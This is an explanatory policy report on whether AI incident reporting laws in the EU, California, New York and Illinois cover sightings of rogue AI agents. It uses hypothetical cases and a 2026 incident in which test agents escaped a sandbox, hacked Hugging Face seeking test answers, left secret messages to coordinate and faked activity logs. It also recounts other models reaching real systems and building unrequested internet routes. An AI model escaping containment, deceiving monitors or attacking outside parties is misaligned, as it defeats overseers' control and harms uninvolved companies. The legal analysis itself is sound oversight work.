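# Whether mandatory AI incident reporting laws would capture sightings of rogue AI agents

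## What counts as a sighting, and how a reporting law works

AI incident reporting laws require AI developers to notify a public authority of certain dangerous events involving their systems. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted a law that requires developers of the most capable models to report such events. It is less clear whether these laws would require anyone to report an AI agent found operating outside the control of the people who built or deployed it, because the agent may not yet have harmed anybody.

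The question took on practical importance in the summer of 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

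### Agents, weights and frontier models

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model writes. The model itself only turns text into more text. The program gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. The model writes an action, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or someone stops it. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests for an hour work this way.

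California's and New York's statutes both regulate AI models, and neither defines "agent". California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an AI model as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The commands an agent issues are outputs of that kind, so the lack of a definition does not in itself exclude agents from the law.

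A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware is technically able to run the model without the developer's permission. Most companies that sell access to their best models therefore keep the weights on servers they control, where they can read the logs and cut off a user. Other developers publish their weights. Once someone has downloaded one of these open-weight models, the developer cannot see what that copy does or switch it off. The same is mostly true when someone steals a copy of a closed model.

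The California and New York laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers, would need a little over three years to perform that many. The count includes later rounds of training that the developer applies to an existing model. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computation. Wharton's *SB 53*, an overview by Jon Iwry, says the California law covers a handful of companies. The EU has its own category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

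### When an agent is rogue, and why a sighting is not a harm

A rogue agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world outside the control or authorisation of its developer and user. It might have become rogue through a gap in a test environment, through an instruction that the model interpreted too broadly, or because the person who launched it lost track of it. Autonomy alone does not make an agent rogue. Most agents work for long stretches with nobody watching each step, as their users intend. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight still has control of it, having set the task and being able to read its logs in the morning and end the process. The two state legislatures also distinguished autonomy from loss of control. Their lists of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe include, as separate items, certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention,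 or supervision" and evading the control of the developer or user.

An agent that a criminal uses to attack a bank is not rogue in this sense, because it is doing what its user wants. The bank may not be able to tell the difference, since its security staff see a stream of commands that looks the same whether or not a person is reading the results.

A sighting is anyone's observation of a rogue agent or its traces, whether or not harm has followed. The traces can be slight, such as unexplained log entries, an unfamiliar process on a server, a bill that no human customer seems to have paid, or forum messages that programs seem to have left for one another. Unlike a harm, which has a victim and usually a date, a sighting may have neither, and the observer often cannot say what the thing was, whose it was, or whether it is still running. An unattributed agent is one that has been observed but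 not yet traced to a model or a developer, and attribution is the work of tracing it.

Reporting sightings could help an authority find a rogue agent while there are still few copies of it. A single odd log entry is weak evidence, but an authority that receives similar entries from several companies might recognise the same agent in all of them. Many reports would probably be false alarms, however, because ordinary automated scripts and human intruders with good tools leave similar traces. An office that receives thousands of vague reports may miss a real sighting. Companies would also have to disclose details of their own security failures on weak evidence that a rogue agent was involved.

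In the findings that open each statute, both legislatures wrote that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". This wording leans towards early warning, because an emerging risk has not yet produced its harm. California's findings also list loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which otherwise follows California's wording closely, leaves loss of control out of its findings. Findings can guide a court in interpreting an unclear provision, but they impose no duty to report, which depends on the operative sections and their definitions.

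### The laws and their dates

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. During the year in between, providers had to follow the rules but faced no fines, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which sets the dates, delayed the article on fines. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, spent that year in talks with providers about compliance. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can now demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a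 provider's worldwide annual turnover. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, follow on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin gave both dates in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

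New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the final one, an amendment that replaced most of the text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a sighting in 2026 creates no duty under it. DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register, as Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

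Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. It adds independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Four questions about any reporting duty

A reporting duty binds an observer only if several conditions all hold. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a hospital that loses a laptop full of unencrypted patient records must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss. The duty applies because the regulation covers this kind of loss, the hospital is responsible for the data, and it knows that the laptop is missing and what was on it. A passenger who finds the laptop on a train may know just as much about what happened, but has no duty to notify the authority because the passenger is not responsible for the data.

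The same conditions, put as questions, apply to an AI agent.

1. Is the event covered? Every reporting law names the event that triggers a report. In the state laws it is a "critical safety incident", which the legislatures defined by four categories, and in the EU AI Act it is a "serious incident", which depends on the harm the event leads to. Lawmakers can define such an event by its outcome, such as a death, or by conduct, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. A sighting without harm can satisfy only a definition by conduct.

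2. Is the observer covered? SB 53 obliges a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and New York's act has the same wording. Members of the public may also send reports in both states, but neither statute obliges them to. The difference carries over to the receiving end: the state office must review what developers send in and may choose whether to review what the public sends.

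3. Does the observer know enough? For a developer, two separate facts are at issue: that something reportable happened, and that its own model was involved. A developer with complete logs may learn both within the hour. A company that finds an unknown agent in its network may be sure of the intrusion and never learn which model was behind it. The laws also set different standards of knowledge. California's duty depends on the developer "discovering" the incident, while in New York it is enough that the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief.

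4. Has a deadline started? California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours where the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both states the clock runs from what the developer knows, and the date of the event itself does not start it. An agent could therefore be loose for months before any report is late.

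If the answer to any of these questions is no, the law doesn't require a report, but the possible remedies differ. A legislature can rewrite a definition that leaves out escapes that hurt nobody, and it can extend the duty to the company that sees the agent if that company isn't already covered. If nobody can tell whose agent it is, an amended law could at most require a report of an unidentified agent, and finding the developer would remain a technical problem.

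### Five test cases

The cases below are hypothetical. They differ in who sees the agent, how much that observer can find out about the model behind it, and whether any developer could still switch the agent off. No one has been hurt in any of them.

1. A developer finds its own agent outside its test environment. The agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, a closed set of computers with no route to the outside, and the developer's staff discover that it has been acting on machines beyond it. They know which model it runs on, they have its logs, and they can shut it down.

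2. A company finds an unattributed agent in its network. The company does not develop AI. Its security staff see a program that tries commands, reads the error messages and changes its approach, much as a language model would. They can block it, but they cannot tell which model it uses, where that model is running, or whether a person is directing it.

3. A hosting firm finds an agent that runs on an open-weight model and pays for its own server. The firm rents out computers, and one of its customers turns out to be a program with no person behind the account. Because the weights are on the rented machine, the firm may be able to identify the model. That leads it to the developer who published the weights, who has no connection to this copy and may never have heard of it.

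4. Researchers find traces of many agents on a public website. The traces might be messages in which the agents pass one another information or divide up work. The researchers can read what is on the site and have no access to the machines that posted it. They cannot be certain how many agents there are, and the agents may run on models from more than one developer.

5. A model's weights have been copied out and are running elsewhere. The copy is on hardware that the developer does not control, and whoever runs it can remove the safeguards that the developer placed around the original. The copying may have been the work of a thief, of an employee or of the model itself. The developer may know exactly which model it has lost and still have no idea what the copy is doing.

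## What California, New York and Illinois define as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report, identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observed in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition's four categories match in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the final act. Illinois's law, SB 315, is the latest of the three. Its governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

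An event needs to fit only one category. The statutes number the categories without naming them, so the names here are shorthand.

1. Weights: someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them (copies them out), and death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control: a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
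4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

### The definition of catastrophic risk

The catastrophe and deception categories both depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must be both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether developing, storing, using or deploying it, will contribute materially to harm on a very large scale. Harm reaches that scale if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage to property, including its loss, exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

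- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is very close to what makes an agent rogue, but the definition includes it as only one of the ways a catastrophe might happen, and the same threshold of deaths or damage applies to all of them. An escaped agent that could at worst run up a few million dollars in cloud bills therefore doesn't pose a catastrophic risk.

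The words "single incident" also make the threshold hard to apply, because rogue agents may do small amounts of damage in many places. Suppose an agent breaks into 2,000 companies and costs each one $600,000. The total of $1.2 billion is over the threshold only if the whole campaign counts as one incident. The statutes don't define "incident" or "cyberattack".

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information a model outputs that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An agent is a model combined with other software, so a developer might try to blame the program that executed the commands. That argument would probably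 fail if the model wrote the commands, because writing them is a material contribution.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property in California or New York. Even if bad publicity after an escape cut a developer's market value by billions of dollars, none of that loss would count toward the threshold.

### The categories that require harm

One minor injury is enough to meet the harm requirement in the weights category. But the theft of a model is not in itself a critical safety incident. If a thief copies the weights in March and uses the copy to help poison someone in October, the theft does not meet the definition until October at the earliest. The category applies regardless of who copies the weights, so a model that copied out its own weights would be treated like a human thief. Downloading an open-weight model falls outside the category because the developer has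 authorised everyone to do it.

None of the statutes defines "loss of control". The closest guidance is the phrase about evading the control of the developer or user, which suggests that loss of control by either one would be enough. A court might also include a malfunction in which a model does something dangerous without evading anyone. On any reading, someone has to be physically hurt, so an agent that empties bank accounts or deletes a company's records and every backup does not fall into this category if nobody is injured.

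Only the catastrophe category covers purely financial harm, and its wording can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the deaths or damage have passed the threshold. Arnold and Llerena appear to read it this way, since they describe the required harm as ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. On the looser reading, the risk materialises once the model does the dangerous thing, and any harm that follows is enough. If engineers stopped an autonomous attack on a power grid after $20 million of damage, when it could have caused billions, the attack would be reportable only on the looser reading. The stricter reading fits the word "materialization" better, because the definition describes a risk of mass harm, and that harm did not occur. Both readings require some harm, so a sighting without harm would not qualify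 under either.

### Deceiving the developer

The deception category is the only one that an event can meet before anyone is harmed. It has several conditions, all of which must hold at once. Suppose an agent is working on a long programming task inside a developer's laboratory, where a firewall blocks the internet and a monitoring program reads every command.

The agent must use deceptive techniques. If it forges log entries to appear idle while it connects to an outside machine, it has deceived the people who rely on the logs. But an agent that goes through a network port someone forgot to close, with every command logged, has bypassed a control without hiding anything. Many real escapes will fall between these two cases. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, particularly if it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and that conduct that looks deceptive may also be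 a system using every available means to finish its task.

Deception counts only if it is against the frontier developer. An agent that rents a server under a false name has deceived the cloud company, not the developer. Arnold and Llerena recount a case from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which a model asked to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. METR was running the test, so a trick like that would deceive an outside evaluator and would not count unless it also deceived the developer.

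The purpose or effect must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that falsely claims in its final message that all the software tests passed deceives the developer if the developer's staff read the message. Whether this subverts "monitoring" depends on how broadly the term is read. It clearly covers a program that scans for dangerous commands, but may not cover an engineer checking the quality of the work.

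The behaviour must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers sometimes give a model a chance to switch off its own monitoring to see whether it will. If they had to report every time a model did so, the number of reports the authorities received would mostly reflect how much testing each developer does. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit this particular behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think that deception during a test of something else, such as hacking ability, arguably still counts.

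Finally, the manner of the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The full definition of catastrophic risk applies, including the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agent that forges a timestamp to conceal a skipped check may meet every other condition, but the episode is poor evidence that mass deaths have become more likely. The legislatures did not specify a baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's estimate of this model's risk before the event or the risk from earlier models.

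The statutory condition uses the verb "demonstrates", and an event can demonstrate a risk without adding to it. If staff catch an agent within a minute and shut it down, the episode may have created no new danger, but it could still be evidence that the model is far better at evading its monitors than anyone had believed. The law firm Davis Polk's summary of the New York act describes a different condition, deception that "materially increases catastrophic risks".

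Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. They argue that almost any gain in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the statute. One could reasonably reply that evading control is one of the listed routes to a catastrophe, so a model that evades its developer's monitors by deception has shown that it can take the first step. The disagreement is over how much evidence a developer needs about the remaining steps. The deception makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely if the model can also attack power grids, for example, but it may not if the model has mediocre programming skills and did little after escaping.

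Incidents also tend to meet one of the conditions on deception and risk without meeting the other. An agent that escapes through technical skill alone may show alarming abilities without deceiving anyone, while an agent that tells its developer an obvious lie may show no ability to cause a disaster. The category covers only cases where a capable model deceives its own developer, outside a test for deception, in a way that raises the risk of mass harm. Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that a developer often cannot establish that an agent was deceptive, or that the risk has risen, without the kind of investigation that an incident report is supposed to trigger.

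### The five cases under each category

Assuming that the observer is covered by the law and knows whose frontier model is involved, the test cases depend only on the definition of a critical safety incident. Both assumptions are generous. Nobody has been hurt in any of the cases.

| Case | Weights | Catastrophe | Loss of control | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer finds its own agent outside the sandbox | Fails: no injury, and the agent may never have touched the weights | Fails: no harm | Fails: no injury | Possible, if the agent deceived the developer and the episode demonstrates the added risk |
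| 2. Company finds an agent in its network | Fails: no injury and no access to weights | Fails: no harm | Fails: no injury | Fails on the company's evidence: nothing shows deception of the developer |
| 3. Hosting firm finds an agent on an open-weight model | Fails: no injury, and the access was authorised | Fails: no harm | Fails: no injury | Fails: the developer has no controls or monitoring over this copy |
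| 4. Researchers find traces of many agents on a website | Fails: no injury and no sign of access to weights | Fails: no harm | Fails: no injury | Fails unless the traces show the agents deceiving their developer |
| 5. A model's weights are running elsewhere | Fails: no injury | Fails: no harm | Fails: no injury | Fails if a person made the copy; possible if the model did so by deception |

In case 1, whether the developer must report depends on how the agent got out. If the agent openly used a gap the developer had left in its sandbox, the developer has nothing to report. If the agent disguised its traffic to get past the monitoring program, the developer has to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its own staff make that judgement first, and they have reasons to answer no.

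The classification of Case 2 could change with evidence from the developer. Suppose the agent runs on the developer's servers and reaches the company's network over the internet. To keep working, it may be disguising its requests to get past the developer's filters against hacking. That would be deception of the developer, but the evidence is in the developer's logs, and the company sees only the commands that arrive.

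Messages between agents on a public website, as in case 4, would be relevant to deception if the agents were exchanging advice on how to hide from their developer's monitoring, though a plan to deceive is weaker evidence than actual deception. Messages are not deceptive merely because they are strange or divide up work. If the agents run on several developers' models, the conditions apply to each model separately.

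In Case 5, a burglar's theft of the weights is not a critical safety incident until somebody is injured, but a model that copies itself out by tricking its developer's monitoring may create one immediately. This is the oddest result of the cases, because the loss and the danger from the copy are the same whether a burglar, an employee or the model itself copied out the weights.

### How California narrowed the wording

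An earlier version of California's bill, dated 8 July 2025, covered more incidents than the final law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it for a hearing on 16 July. Under that version, accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a model's weights without authorisation was a critical safety incident even if no one was harmed. Loss of control was reportable if it caused death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property". The deception category had the exception for evaluations but did not require the deception to demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk.

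The definition of catastrophic risk also changed after July, mostly by becoming narrower. The July version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fit the agent that breaks into 2,000 companies. Its list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one. It also included crimes committed with "limited" human intervention, whereas the final text covers them only if there was no meaningful oversight. The final text is broader in one respect, because it lowers the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

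The categories were in their final form by the hearing on 11 September. The committee's September analysis lists the ways in which the bill "has been narrowed" to address opponents' concerns, including by limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Comparing the two texts shows that this refers to the weights category, which now required death or bodily injury. The loss-of-control category had always required harm, but financial harm was no longer enough. The analysis does not specifically mention the new condition on deception, though the committee may have meant to cover it in another entry, on "narrowing and refining various definitions".

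The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it, while Anthropic supported it. The analysis doesn't link particular changes to particular opponents. A practical argument for requiring harm is that "unauthorized access" to weights could include an engineer opening a folder without the right permission, while developers can apply an injury test quickly. Arnold and Llerena object that officials and the public will usually have heard of an event that kills many people, so a law that waits for such harm produces little new information.

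The July wording would have made a clear difference in case 5, because the developer would have had to report the theft itself. It would have removed the hardest condition in case 1, but the developer would still have had to decide whether its agent had used deception to subvert the developer's controls. Cases 2, 3 and 4 would mostly still not have qualified, because their observers have no evidence of stolen weights, harm or a deceived developer.

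### What New York's first definition would have caught

New York began much further from the current text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the term "safety incident". It included any known occurrence of "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. It also included four kinds of event in which nobody need have come to harm:

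- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- the unauthorised use of a frontier model.

An event of one of these kinds was a safety incident only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

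The clause on autonomous behaviour describes a rogue agent directly and does not mention deception, injury or the developer's monitoring. On the same generous assumptions, all five cases could fit at least one item on the list. The agent outside its sandbox in case 1 is acting beyond what anyone requested, and its escape may also be a critical failure of a control. The agents in cases 2, 3 and 4 fit the clause on autonomous behaviour if no user asked for what they are doing. This includes the open-weight model in case 3, because the clause applies whether or not the developer has any control over the copy. The copied weights in case 5 fit the item on theft and escape, regardless of who took them.

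Developers would then have had to report only the events that met the evidence condition. This condition resembles the last one in today's deception category, but the increase in risk did not have to be material, and it applied to a far wider range of events. The theft of a model that can help design a biological weapon would probably have met it. An agent quietly renting a server and answering emails for money might not have, because evading control was not itself a listed route to critical harm, and the developer would have needed evidence of a link to weapons or to serious autonomous crime.

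The drawback of this breadth was that common mistakes, such as a coding assistant deleting a folder nobody asked it to delete, also count as autonomous behavior outside a user's request. Only the evidence condition would have kept them out of the reporting system. Developers would have had to judge repeatedly whether that condition was met, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

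Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then bargained for some stronger terms. They kept the original 72-hour deadline, but the 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced its definition of "safety incident" with California's four categories. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The new incident definition removed three of the four original grounds for reporting a sighting without harm, and most of the fourth.

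### What still differs between the states

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the definitions in the Illinois act closely follow those in California and New York. The remaining differences are in the provisions around the shared definition.

New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The word "operating" might cover an escaped copy on a server in Manhattan. Morrison Foerster contrasts this with California's law, which is not expressly limited to developers based in California and so may reach beyond the state. California's law and the engrossed Illinois bill also encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold, which New York's act does not do.

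The states differ more in how the definition could change. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". A change to the four categories of incident would therefore have to start outside this annual review. The Illinois bill requires the state's emergency management agency to include any recommended changes to the act in an annual report, first due by January 2029.

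New York's office must also recommend any changes it thinks necessary, in a report due every year from 2028. It may go further and consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The statute's examples, which are expressly not exhaustive, include information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore try to require reports of escapes that fall outside the four categories, without waiting for the legislature. A developer could object that this would rewrite a definition the legislature had deliberately narrowed.

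## Why California did not treat the Hugging Face intrusion as reportable

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and, for an accurate result, had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents ran in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They escaped to the internet through that service and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that the company might be storing the answers to the test. This is OpenAI's account, as retold in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

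The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content they found the agents had opened was five datasets that looked related to hacking tests.

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face was therefore in the same position as the company in case 2, which finds an unattributed agent in its network. OpenAI should have been in the position of the developer in case 1, which has the logs and can shut the agents down, but it had not noticed they were gone.

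### The state's answer

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

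Snow's answer is easy to defend for three of the four categories of critical safety incident. The categories for model weights and loss of control both require physical injury, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face's losses were far too small to count as a catastrophe, which rules out the third.

The answer is slightly less certain if the catastrophe category is read more loosely, so that any harm is enough. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences. But the attack would still have had to pose a catastrophic risk, and an attempt to get test answers probably did not.

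Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had a different complaint about the threshold. According to the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she told the witnesses that a loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. She conflated two categories. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, while a loss of control is reportable once it has injured one person. She was still right that the law leaves "gaping holes", because a serious cyberattack that injures nobody can meet neither threshold. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

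Cal OES receives the reports, but the state's Attorney General enforces the duty to send them and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. Snow's statement is useful evidence of how the state understands its own law, but the Attorney General or a court could interpret the law differently.

### Whether the agents' conduct fits the deception category

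Nobody was injured, so the case for a report depends on the deception category. In July, before the hearing, Arnold and Llerena applied that category's conditions to the incident and found each one arguable.

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks like deceiving the developer. But public reporting at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide anything.

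Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The condition on catastrophic risk remained the main obstacle. They concluded that the law was unclear and that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report.

OpenAI's own statements make it easier to argue that the incident met the condition on catastrophic risk, because the company conceded in them that the incident demonstrated something about risk. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and described it as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. At the hearing, John Lindsay, who works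 on OpenAI's security, said the incident was a real-world example of AI autonomously carrying out an attack from start to finish.

OpenAI has not conceded that the risk was catastrophic or that it had materially increased. Lindsay also told the committees that three unusual conditions had combined: a highly persistent model that existed only inside the company, reduced safeguards, and a channel the agents had improvised to pass information between separate test runs. He said OpenAI does not normally deploy its models this way. On that view, the episode shows what a model can do with reduced safeguards, and the public's risk from the released versions may have changed very little. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a danger that exists only inside the laboratory still counts.

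### Whether the law excludes tests

The statute does not exclude evaluations as broadly as KQED and Mission Local reported. KQED's simpler explanation for the missing report was that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Mission Local similarly describes the reporting duty as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

The exclusion appears only in the deception category, and it covers only deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and the agents were supposed to defeat controls that were part of the exercise, not the sandbox OpenAI used to contain them. This weakens a possible argument that a hacking test elicits the same behavior because hacking always involves getting round controls.

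The other three categories have no exception for tests. If an agent escaped from an evaluation and disabled a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient, the developer would have to report a loss of control regardless of what it had been testing. KQED also describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the deception category.

An earlier test of an Anthropic model fits the purpose of the exclusion more closely. According to KQED, in April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of the model, called Mythos, to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, and if it used deception to get out, that was behaviour the test was meant to elicit. It then also built a route to the wider internet, which nobody had asked for. Whether the exclusion covers that step too depends on how narrowly one describes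 the behaviour the researcher was trying to elicit.

### What METR and Redwood found

On 26 August, sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to conduct. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

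The faked logs are the most important of these findings for SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had been unable to say whether the agents hid their actions, but an agent that falsifies the record of its actions has hidden them. There is also less need to argue about the agent's intentions, because a false log misleads whoever relies on it. OpenAI could still reply that the fakes were aimed at the program that scored the test, and that cheating on a score does not subvert "controls or monitoring". Whether that reply holds depends on which logs the agents changed and who was supposed to read them.

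The secret messages are weaker evidence of deception. Agents that divide up work through an unapproved channel have escaped a restriction, but they have deceived the developer only if they disguised the channel or its contents. Lindsay had already told the Assembly about the channel on 10 August, so Cal OES could have taken it into account in its position.

The coordination matters more to the condition on catastrophic risk, because hundreds of agents attacking together could do far more damage than one and are harder to stop. Their coordination makes the incident better evidence that a similar group could one day cause a catastrophe, but it still doesn't show that these agents could have caused $1 billion in damage.

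With the August findings included, the incident probably meets the conditions on deception and on evaluations. Whether it meets the condition on catastrophic risk is unclear. A careful lawyer could advise OpenAI either way, so the company's position is less secure than Snow's statement suggests.

METR and Redwood could not settle this question because they had agreed to limits on their work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and repaired them. Some of these topics bear directly on whether the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring or the monitoring was so poor that they did not have to.

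Cal OES does not appear to have reconsidered its view. Mission Local's article, published after the METR and Redwood findings, describes them but reports no change in the office's position. The spokesperson's statement is true, but nobody had argued that every cybersecurity incident should be reportable, and the statement does not explain why an incident with faked logs falls outside the deception category.

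### What the earlier wording would have done

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. That version still required reports of financial damage from a loss of control, and the intrusion, as Arnold and Llerena put it, imposed a real cost on a company that had nothing to do with the test. After the August findings, the faked logs might have been reportable even without any financial loss.

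Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had also described it broadly. His office's press release on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report within 15 days. The break-in at Hugging Face fits both examples in their ordinary sense, but it does not meet the final law's definition of a loss of control.

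Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, but since the attack it has called for strengthening SB 53.

### Other incidents under the same definition

The case for not reporting is clearer for Anthropic's three intrusions. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three occasions when its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the Assembly hearing that the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside company that ran the tests had left the internet connection open, though the models had been told there was none. The organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets, and the models used basic techniques to get in.

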